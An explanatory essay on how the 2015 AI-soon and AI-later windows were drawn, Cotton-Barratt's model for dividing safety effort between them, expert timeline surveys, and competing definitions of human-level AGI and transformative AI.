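# How arrival windows for transformative AI are drawn, and how much strategy depends on them

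## What are the twenty-year and twenty-to-seventy-year windows, and why were they drawn?

Very capable artificial intelligence (AI) may arrive soon or may be decades away, and people who want it to turn out well need to do different work in each case. Kumar (2016) compares having five years left with having thirty in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. With five years, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential safety work, such as making AI systems more transparent, while with thirty they could probably have time for theoretical work. Nobody knows how many years there are, so researchers and funders must divide their effort under uncertainty.

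AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect, which differs between estimates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Transformative AI is a looser idea. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

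Planners most fear an existential catastrophe, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* defines as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one, and a permanent tyranny could be another, even if people lived under it for a million years.

In economics, the marginal value of work is the good that one extra unit of it does, given all the work that will happen anyway. Diminishing returns means that each extra unit tends to achieve less as the total grows. Suppose someone asks friends to check a job application for typing errors. The first friend finds most of them, and the second finds a couple that the first missed. The tenth probably finds none, even if they are just as careful as the first, because nine people have already checked the page.

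### The report of 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this reasoning to dates. He argued that, other things being equal, people should favour work on risks that might come early. Many people will get a chance to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only those already at work can do much about one that arrives in ten. An extra year of effort on the early danger therefore adds to a smaller total, so it may do more good than the low odds of early arrival would suggest. He used a simple model of likelihood, usefulness and total effort to support his view that the world might be underinvesting in the case where AI comes soon.

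How quickly returns diminish matters a good deal here. In an earlier essay on problems whose difficulty nobody can judge even to the nearest power of ten, Cotton-Barratt suggested as a rule of thumb that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from ten researchers to twenty would then help as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, so one recruit would add a hundred times as much in the smaller group.

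To compare the two cases he had to say what "soon" meant. In his general discussion it means within the next two decades, and "later" means the five or so decades after that. His model has tighter definitions:

- AI-soon is the safety problem people face if they "first have to deal with roughly human-level artificial general intelligence" within 20 years.
- AI-later is the problem they face if that first happens 20 to 70 years from the time of writing.

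Counted from 2015, the AI-soon window runs to 2035 and the AI-later window from 2035 to 2085.

Because of the word "first", no possible future falls into both windows. A world that reaches human-level AGI in 2030 belongs to AI-soon, even though such systems would presumably still exist in 2060. The windows also describe when the AI arrives, not when anyone does the work. Cotton-Barratt was comparing two uses of an extra hour in 2015, one that would help if AI came by 2035 and another that would help if it came later.

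### Why he cut at twenty years and stopped at seventy

Cotton-Barratt granted that possible arrival dates form a continuum, but he split them in two to keep the analysis simple. The obvious drawback is that the split groups arrival in 2034 with arrival in 2017 rather than 2036.

Cotton-Barratt put the line at twenty years because he had the impression that strategies might "naturally bifurcate" around there. Persuading more people to take up careers in AI safety could take decades to have an effect, so it would help little if AI arrives within twenty years. In that case, people need to work on the problem directly, for example on value loading, the question of how to give a machine the values its makers intend. They may also need to guess what kind of AI is coming and solve the problem only for that kind, whereas people with more time would look for a general solution. If AI is further off,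 slower efforts such as recruitment have time to produce results. Cotton-Barratt built on a 2014 essay by Toby Ord for the Global Priorities Project, which put most of the risk from AI some 25 to 35 years ahead and so favoured groundwork first and direct research later.

Cotton-Barratt based the twenty-year line on a view about how long preparations take, not on a forecast of AI. He offered no evidence that the strategies diverge at twenty years rather than at twelve or thirty. He called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and invited readers to substitute another. A different line would leave the structure of the analysis intact, but it could change the answer, because it changes how likely each window is and how much work each problem will attract. He suggested that planners keep a portfolio, with separate efforts aimed at each window, rather than pick one and forget the other.

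He explained in one sentence why he stopped at seventy years. He wrote that AI might well not arrive within that time, but he left that possibility out because present work is likely to matter less in that case.

### What people expected in 2015

The field of AI risk was tiny. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about $1 million each. A couple of newer organisations also worked on the subject, and Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

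Many prominent researchers thought there was no hurry. Andrew Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, a remark that Karnofsky quoted as typical of one camp. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says that even most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI guessed it was still at least decades away. AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, and some guessed hundreds of years. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he thought the claim needed a long defence.

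Cotton-Barratt therefore wrote that "almost everyone agrees" AI is much more likely to come later than soon. His colleagues mostly shared this view. Eight estimates from the institute, given after a discussion, had a median of 0.22 for the odds of AI-soon against AI-later. That is about an 18% chance of soon and 82% of later, excluding arrival after 2085 or never. But the estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, so at least one colleague thought AI-soon was more likely.

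Polls from the time also put more probability on the later window, but by a smaller margin. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If the chance rises evenly between 2022 and 2040, it is just under 40% by 2035, which leaves a little over 50% for the following fifty years. The odds of the earlier window against the later one are then roughly three to four, rather than one to five.

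There are reasons to discount that figure. Only 31% of the people approached replied, and 72 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences devoted to AGI, who might be expected to be optimistic about it. The 29 respondents from the group of most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for even odds, and the same arithmetic gives about 27% by 2035. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists seven such polls in which the median date for even odds fell between 2035 and 2050, and none put it before Cotton-Barratt's line. "More likely later" was therefore a fair report of expert opinion in 2015, but "much more likely" fit the views of his own circle better than the poll results.

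### The fear of wasted work

Cotton-Barratt made a second argument, separate from his model. When early arrival is unlikely, it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for it, because people "hate being wrong and looking silly". Suppose the right probability is 1%, a figure he chose for illustration. In 99 cases out of 100, AI does not come early. By then everyone understands the subject better, so the chance looks in hindsight as if it had been practically zero, and the work looks like a waste.

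Readers wanted to know what such work would involve. In the comments under his online announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working out ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn them easily. He conceded that all of these could prove useless. They might still be worth trying for the chance that they would help.

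He also thought that people's preference for close, concrete problems might have the opposite effect and draw too much effort to the early case. On balance he judged the fear of embarrassment to be the stronger influence, though he had no data on either and presented this as a brief analysis. He worried about overcorrecting, too. If work on early arrival grew large and seemed to promise that AI was imminent, and twenty years then passed without it, getting attention for the later, more likely case could be harder. He believed that people could guard against this.

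### Three choices to watch

Anyone who borrows the two windows takes over three choices with them: the boundary, the outer limit and the event that counts as arrival.

The boundary between AI-soon and AI-later moves unless it is tied to a fixed date. When Cotton-Barratt wrote "the next 20 years", the phrase meant the years to 2035. At the end of 2026 it means the years to 2046, so a planner who keeps the phrase has moved eleven years from AI-later into AI-soon. If the planner keeps the 2035 date instead, less than half of the original AI-soon window is left.

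The outer limit is probably less of a problem. Of the experts who gave Müller and Bostrom a year for a 90% chance, half named 2075 or earlier, which leaves less than a tenth of the probability for the time after 2085. But another 28 respondents answered "never" at that level of confidence, so a sizeable minority saw a real chance that no such machine would ever exist. Leaving out futures in which AI arrives after 2085 or never does not bias a comparison between the two windows, provided that present work would do little for a world where AI arrives in 2100. It does matter to someone choosing between work on AI and work on some other risk, who needs to know how likely AI is to arrive in either window.

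The event is the least precisely defined of the three. Cotton-Barratt did not say what "roughly human-level" required, and he acknowledged that his two problems were not "crisply defined". Müller and Bostrom had kept "human-level" out of their question because they found the phrase elusive. Transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense could arrive before anything that deserves to be called human-level. This vagueness now matters in practice. The AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events kept to their recent pace. That is seven years before the window closes in 2035, but a planner still has to decide whether a machine that can take over programming is "roughly human-level" AGI.

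## How does the two-window model turn arrival dates into an allocation of effort?

Cotton-Barratt compared an extra hour of work on AI-soon with an extra hour on AI-later using only the ratio of the good each would do. He did not try to measure either in absolute terms, because people have no settled way to weigh a small cut in existential risk against more ordinary benefits. Much of what is hard to measure cancels out of the ratio.

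He wrote S for the AI-soon problem and L for AI-later. For either problem X, p(X) is the probability that people will face it, m(X) is the chance that one more unit of work will solve it, and v(X) is the value of that unit. Extra work pays off only if the problem arises and the work makes the difference, so the value is the product of the two chances:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Dividing one problem by the other gives

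v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [m(S)/m(L)]

A result above 1 favours AI-soon, and one below 1 favours AI-later. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-soon has a 20% chance and AI-later 80%. If an extra year of work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving the AI-soon problem and a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the AI-later problem, the ratio is ¼ × 10, or 2.5. The year should go to AI-soon, even though AI is four times as likely to come later.

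People can guess at p directly. They have much less information about m, because nobody in 2015 knew how hard it would be to make human-level AI safe. Cotton-Barratt therefore asked what m looks like when that difficulty is unknown.

### Why unknown difficulty gives logarithmic returns

In his earlier essay on such problems, Cotton-Barratt supposed that a problem takes D units of work to solve, that any less work achieves nothing, and that nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test for this degree of ignorance, he suggested checking that people would not put more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X, for any number X.

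Someone that unsure has little reason to think that D lies between 10 and 100 rather than between 100 and 1,000. The simplest way to write this down is to spread the probability evenly across powers of ten, from x, the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough, up to y, the largest. The chance of success by the time total work reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose x is one researcher-year and y is 10,000. The chance of success is then 25% after 10 researcher-years, 50% after 100 and 75% after 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 takes 90 researcher-years, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 and adds the same 25 points. An extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance of success by about a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large. After z researcher-years, the chance that one more solves the problem is 1/(wz), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x, or about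 0.11% at 100 researcher-years and 0.011% at 1,000.

The total z matters far more here than w, the spread of possible difficulties. If one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and another's three, their values of w differ only by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt therefore dropped w from the short version of his model. In a companion essay on cost-effectiveness, he reached much the same formula for the value of research in general, with one term for the size of the benefit, one for how little work the problem has had, and one for how tractable it is. He pointed out that tractability, the hardest term to guess, is inside a logarithm and so can seldom change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

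The even spread is only an approximation, but the 1/z result does not depend on it. If a person starts from total ignorance about scale and learns only that z units of work have failed so far, their distribution for D is Pareto, and the chance of success per extra unit is a constant divided by z.

Some evidence for logarithmic returns also comes from whole fields of research. Cotton-Barratt cited Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, and American drug approvals have roughly followed it. But Cotton-Barratt also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors and found that their number grew logarithmically only in mature fields. In young fields, and AI safety was a very young one in 2015, it grew faster, with the square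 root of the total number of contributors.

The reasoning fails outright if people know something about the limits of D. Suppose a problem includes a long, predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of work. Then the first 999 units cannot solve the problem, however neglected it is. Under AI-soon, making AI safe might take more work than anybody could do by 2035. An extra year of work would then not help, and the scarcity of other workers would no longer be a reason to join in.

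### The direct-work model

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). The denominator, r(X), is the total work the problem will have received by the time people need the answer, if that problem turns out to be the real one. He weighted this work by relevance, so a year spent on the wrong question counts for less than a year spent on the right one.

The top term, n, accounts for the fact that work done long before a problem is often misdirected. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. A researcher might pick the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or lack tools that will only be invented later. Kumar gives the example of people who spend years making neural networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to use a different architecture.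 Ord also counted work that others would have done anyway, but anyone estimating n has to leave this out because r already covers it.

Putting these into the ratio gives the full model:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The last fraction is inverted because more work on a problem makes each further unit less valuable. The odds usually favour AI-later, but the other two terms usually favour AI-soon, since people can see a near problem more clearly and fewer will have time to work on it.

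In his first model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a unit of work now has no effect on how much work anyone else does. He did not believe this, and he built a second model to test the opposite extreme.

### The growth model

If work on each problem attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially, then raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher than it would have been. For example, if a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work and that total grows by 20% a year, one extra researcher-year now makes the total about 38 researcher-years higher after twenty years and 1,470 higher after forty.

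At first sight this is a strong reason to work on AI-later, where the extra year has longer to multiply. But under logarithmic returns only the percentage matters. The total is 1% higher after twenty years and 1% higher after forty, and a 1% increase adds the same chance of success in either case. The date therefore drops out, and what counts is how large a share of the existing total one unit represents. With h(X) for the work done on X so far, m(X) is proportional to 1/h(X), and

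v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

This formula has no nearsightedness term, which makes sense if the point of working now is to bring in other people who will do most of the research later, when they can see the problem more clearly.

Cotton-Barratt doubted these assumptions as well. Interest in a subject depends on more than the work already done on it, and exponential growth normally levels off. He thought both simplifications biased the growth model towards AI-later. He wanted the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

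### The inputs and the two answers

Cotton-Barratt used his colleagues' eight estimates for the odds. For each of the other terms, he had five estimates, which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave without discussion.

| Term | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI-soon against AI-later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of present work on each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
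| r(L)/r(S) | Total work each problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done on each problem so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work does about three times as much good on AI-soon as on AI-later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on AI-later is about one and a half times as valuable.

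These comparisons apply only at the margin. Each unit of work that moves to AI-soon makes the next one less valuable, so people should shift effort only until the ratio falls to 1. In the direct-work model, that happens when the total work expected on AI-soon is 0.22 × 1.5, or about a third, of that expected on AI-later. The median researcher expected a tenth, so this model implies roughly tripling AI-soon's share relative to AI-later. In the growth model, past work on AI-soon should have been about 22% of that on AI-later. The median estimate was a third, so this model implies trimming AI-soon's relative share.

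### How much the inputs matter

The estimates vary so much that the extremes are nearly useless as a guide. With the boundary kept at 2035, combining the lowest estimate of every term in the direct-work model gives 0.12, which favours AI-later by about eight to one, while combining the highest gives 153. For the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably no single researcher held either extreme, since each combines the most one-sided answer to every question.

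Changing one input at a time and leaving the rest at their medians is more informative. In the direct-work model, the lowest odds still give 2.6 and the lowest nearsightedness ratio gives 1.1, so AI-soon stays ahead. The lowest resource ratio, 1.4, is enough to reverse the answer by itself, giving 0.46. AI-soon wins if AI-later will receive more than about three times as much work in total, and four of the five researchers thought it would. Of the 25 possible pairings of the nearsightedness and resource estimates, 19 favour AI-soon when the odds are 0.22.

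The growth model is less secure. Three of the five estimates of past work favour AI-later, but the other two, 6.5 and 10, produce values of 1.4 and 2.2 in favour of AI-soon.

Both models use the odds that AI arrives soon rather than later. Half of the eight estimates of these odds lay between 0.17 and 0.22, though they followed a discussion that may have drawn them together. With the other terms at their medians, AI-soon work comes out ahead in the direct-work model if the odds are better than 1 to 15, or a chance of about 6%, leaving aside arrival after 2085 or never. In the growth model, the odds must be better than 1 to 3, or 25%. Müller and Bostrom's poll implied odds of roughly three to four, which would make the ratio of AI-soon to AI-later value about 11 in the direct-work model and about 2.3 in the growth model, so both would favour AI-soon. The case for AI-later in 2015 depended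 on the institute's view that early arrival was unlikely, and forecasts have changed a good deal since then.

### Cautions about the arithmetic

Cotton-Barratt warned that the result depends quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns did not diminish at all, the resource term would vanish and the direct-work model would give 0.33, which clearly favours AI-later. If success grew with the square root of effort, as Wagner-Döbler's count suggests for young fields, a tenfold difference in resources would make only about a threefold difference in value, and the model would give 1.04, a tie. So the threefold advantage for AI-soon depends on returns diminishing about as fast as the logarithm implies, and the evidence for that is weakest in new fields like this one.

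He also warned readers to compare expected values rather than average the ratio between them. If AI-soon work is worth 1 and AI-later work 10, or the reverse, with equal probability, each is worth 5.5 on average. But the ratio of soon to later averages about 5, and so does the ratio of later to soon, so averaging the ratio could make either kind of work look five times better than the other.

The same care applies to r, because marginal value depends on 1/r, and the average of 1/r is larger than one divided by the average of r. If AI-soon is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, the average total is 550, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much on average as it would be if the total were known to be about 180. Uncertainty about how much work a problem will get therefore raises the value of working on it. The fifty years of AI-later are presumably harder to predict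 than the twenty of AI-soon, so a simple guess at the resource ratio may slightly overstate the relative value of working on AI-soon.

### What the models leave out

In the growth model, Cotton-Barratt treated work on the two problems as independent. He admitted this was unrealistic and was not sure which way the error went. Some research aimed at 2030 will still be useful if AI arrives in 2050, and people who trained on one problem can move to the other. But work on the early window can do harm in the later one if false alarms make people stop listening.

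Other people might also respond to extra work by doing less. In the direct-work model they do not respond, and in the growth model they join in. Cotton-Barratt noted in his essay on cost-effectiveness that new money might, over the long run, displace other funders, who would see that the best opportunities had gone. AI-later leaves more time for this displacement, which would probably count in favour of AI-soon.

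Both models treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) roughly estimates that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. A difference of that size would not reverse an answer of 3.3, but it could decide a close case.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replaced the two windows with a full probability distribution over arrival dates, and the logarithm with an S-shaped curve for the chance of success. On such a curve, the first and last units of work achieve little and the middle ones achieve a lot. A funder with a small budget may then do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, even though hardly anyone else is working on the problem. In most cases, though, they found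 that funders should spend faster than they were, at 5% to 35% of their capital a year, with the highest rate for early arrival and a hard safety problem. They thought the biggest weakness of their model was its poor treatment of research by outsiders, whereas in the direct-work model other people's work is the main reason to favour AI-soon.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result with a different model. It assumes that both the arrival date and the amount of research required follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, donors should spend 5% of their capital a year for the first decade if the median arrival date is a decade away, and nothing for fifty years if it is a century away. In a discussion below the essay, its author adapted the model to labour, with a median date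 of 2050 and a 20% return on building up the workforce. The best plan was then to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050, which is an extreme version of the growth model's logic.

### What Cotton-Barratt concluded

Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the numbers at face value and drew four fairly modest conclusions. One was that work on the two problems was of similar value, in the sense that neither was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. This is the safest of the four, since even the extreme figure of 153 is only about two orders of magnitude. If the values are that similar, an unusually good opportunity in one window would often beat a typical one in the other.

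He also concluded that work on AI-later was useful mainly because it attracted attention and further work, and that people should design it with that in mind. The two answers support this, since AI-later loses by three to one on direct effects and wins only when work leads to more work. His main recommendation was that people should put more effort into AI-soon, though he said the models supported this only weakly. With the median inputs, even an answer halfway between the two models favours AI-soon, so this recommendation fails only if the right answer is close to the growth model's.

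Finally, he recommended more work on the inputs, because swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He received a grant recommendation of $119,670 for this work. According to Kumar, the project was to measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted the right ways to deal with coming challenges. By June 2016 he thought the model also needed to separate futures in which one actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage from futures in which nobody does.

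Cotton-Barratt (2017) reduced the comparison to two factors in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the slides for a talk that January. The ratio of the value of work on the two windows is the odds ratio multiplied by the leverage ratio, where leverage is how much a given effort can change the outcome if AI arrives in that window. Nearsightedness and total resources both help determine leverage, and a planner can add other factors without changing the formula.

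In another talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) replaced the two windows with four: up to 10 years away, 10 to 25, 25 to 60, and beyond 60. He advised against simply picking the window with the highest likelihood times leverage. Leverage falls as others take the best opportunities, and it differs from person to person, especially if AI is close. Someone who already knows the people building AI may be able to do a lot within ten years, while a student about to start a doctorate would finish too late.

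## What does human-level AGI mean, and how far does the definition move the date?

Planners estimating when transformative AI will arrive need to define the event they are dating. Cotton-Barratt called it "roughly human-level artificial general intelligence", which could mean several things. Suppose that in 2031 a company builds a system that does an accountant's paperwork as well as a typical accountant. It costs $500 an hour to run, it cannot go to a client's warehouse to count the stock, and hardly any firm has bought it. Some people would say that human-level AI had arrived, at least in accounting. Others would wait until the system matched the best accountants, cost less than a human accountant, could count the stock, or began to put accountants out of work. These events could be many years apart.

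The word "general" is also ambiguous. It could mean most jobs, every job or every mental ability, and it is unclear whether one machine has to do everything or a different machine could do each job.

### How people have defined it

Anyone who asks for forecasts has to settle at least some of these points. Müller and Bostrom took a typical human as their standard, but a typical human can't perform surgery, so it is unclear whether a machine must match an ordinary person or an ordinary surgeon. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, avoids this problem by comparing machines with the median person paid to do each task. Machines had to beat that person at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, though different machines could do different tasks.

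Other people have chosen quite different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult and leaves out physical skills. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set a much higher bar. It required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

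Some definitions cap the cost of the AI. Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote one for the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They described a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Whole companies could then consist of AI managers and AI workers. They also agreed to count human extinction automatically, along with any AI that changed the world as profoundly even if it could not replace people in every job, which makes the definition less strict than it first sounds.

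In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) gave a similar definition for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked. They called AGI "notoriously thorny" to define and settled on AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. By this definition, a system could count as AGI before it had learned a particular job, as long as teaching it would be quick and cheap.

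| Definition | Standard | Range of work | Limit on cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | None | Not mentioned |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median person paid to do the task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | None | Not mentioned |
| Beckstead and colleagues | Any human who can do the job | Every job, or an equally profound change | $25 an hour | Included, since every job counts |
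| Schukraft and Favaloro | Able to perform the task after training | Nearly all valuable tasks | Roughly human cost | Not mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | None | Excluded |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professional at the 90th percentile | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | Excluded |

### Ability, use and effect

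Most of these definitions describe what AI can do, whereas "transformative AI" mainly describes what AI brings about. Karnofsky gave two definitions of it in 2016. The short one is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution, and nobody could apply it just by testing a machine. The longer one lists three ways to qualify:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that later drives a change of that size.
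- AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI could itself become the main driver of such a change.

Only the jobs test can be applied without waiting to see how history turns out. Karnofsky thought anything that met the longer definition would probably meet the short one too, but neither strictly implies the other.

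Three years later, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it. They had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change from the Black Death or the two world wars.

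Muehlhauser also pointed out that an invention's effects may be more or less guaranteed long before they appear. He suggested that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been certain to transform the world, though most of the transformation was still to come. Anyone who dates transformative AI by its effects therefore has to choose between the year the change becomes inevitable and the year it happens.

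There is usually also a delay between ability and ordinary use. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the wait from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will last less than ten years. If AI reached that ability in 2034 and the gap lasted ten years, AI would not be doing half of those jobs until 2044. Defining the event by use instead of ability would then be enough to move it from AI-soon to AI-later.

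### Turning the definition into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition that people could check piece by piece. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a division of human thinking into broad abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence-test results. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that passes all the tests scores 100% and counts as AGI.

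GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge. It got only 4 for vision, and both models got 0 for storing long-term memories. The memory tests cover things most people do without effort, such as recalling the name of someone they met the day before.

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and at that rate it would reach 100% around 2028. But the score for storing memories did not rise at all, so extrapolating it gives no date for a system that passes everything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind a very high score in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of averaging them would give both models zero.

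Hendrycks and colleagues specified that they were measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system with a poor memory might still replace many workers if employers could arrange the work around that weakness, while a system with a perfect score could lack the specialised knowledge that clients pay a tax lawyer for. The score is therefore more useful for identifying what current systems cannot do than for predicting when the changes that planners worry about will come.

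### The same researchers, different words

Surveys that use different definitions usually also ask different people, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in dates comes from the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by randomly assigning questions within one group. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before.

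Of these, 1,714 gave forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, answered by 774 people, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

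Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve for all tasks reached 50% in 2047, and the one for all occupations reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. Because these dates come from averaged curves, they are not quite the same as the median researcher's answer.

The result is odd because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

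Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap but suggested several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

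The form of the question matters even when the definition stays the same. Half of the researchers gave the year in which they expected a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The midpoint for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among those who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. The median dates from Müller and Bostrom's four groups of experts were only ten years apart, from 2040 to 2050, so the wording of a survey can apparently matter more than the choice of experts.

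The gap between tasks and occupations has lasted through every wave of the survey, though it is shrinking. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its dates:

| When researchers answered | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
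| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest survey answers were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Only 10% of the people invited took part, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The forecasts may well be out of date, but they are still good evidence of how wording affects the answers. On Cotton-Barratt's calendar, 2042 falls early in the AI-later window and 2098 falls after it closes.

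One way to deal with the gap between the two wordings is to treat it as part of the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines them and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Its summary gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is more honest than picking the question that gives the preferred answer, but a 55-year range is not much help to someone deciding whether to plan for AI arriving soon or later.

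### Multiplying the requirements

Each requirement in a strict definition is another condition that might not be met in time. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders based *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, on this point. They read the contest's definition strictly, as requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Their reading excludes a brilliant system that is too expensive for most uses, as well as a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

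They listed ten steps that would all have to succeed by 2043. For each one, they estimated the chance of success on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
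| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. The definition accounts for much of why the result is so low. It requires AI to be cheap, do physical work and be available throughout the economy, which is why there are steps about running costs, robots, and chips and electricity. The other seven figures multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times as high.

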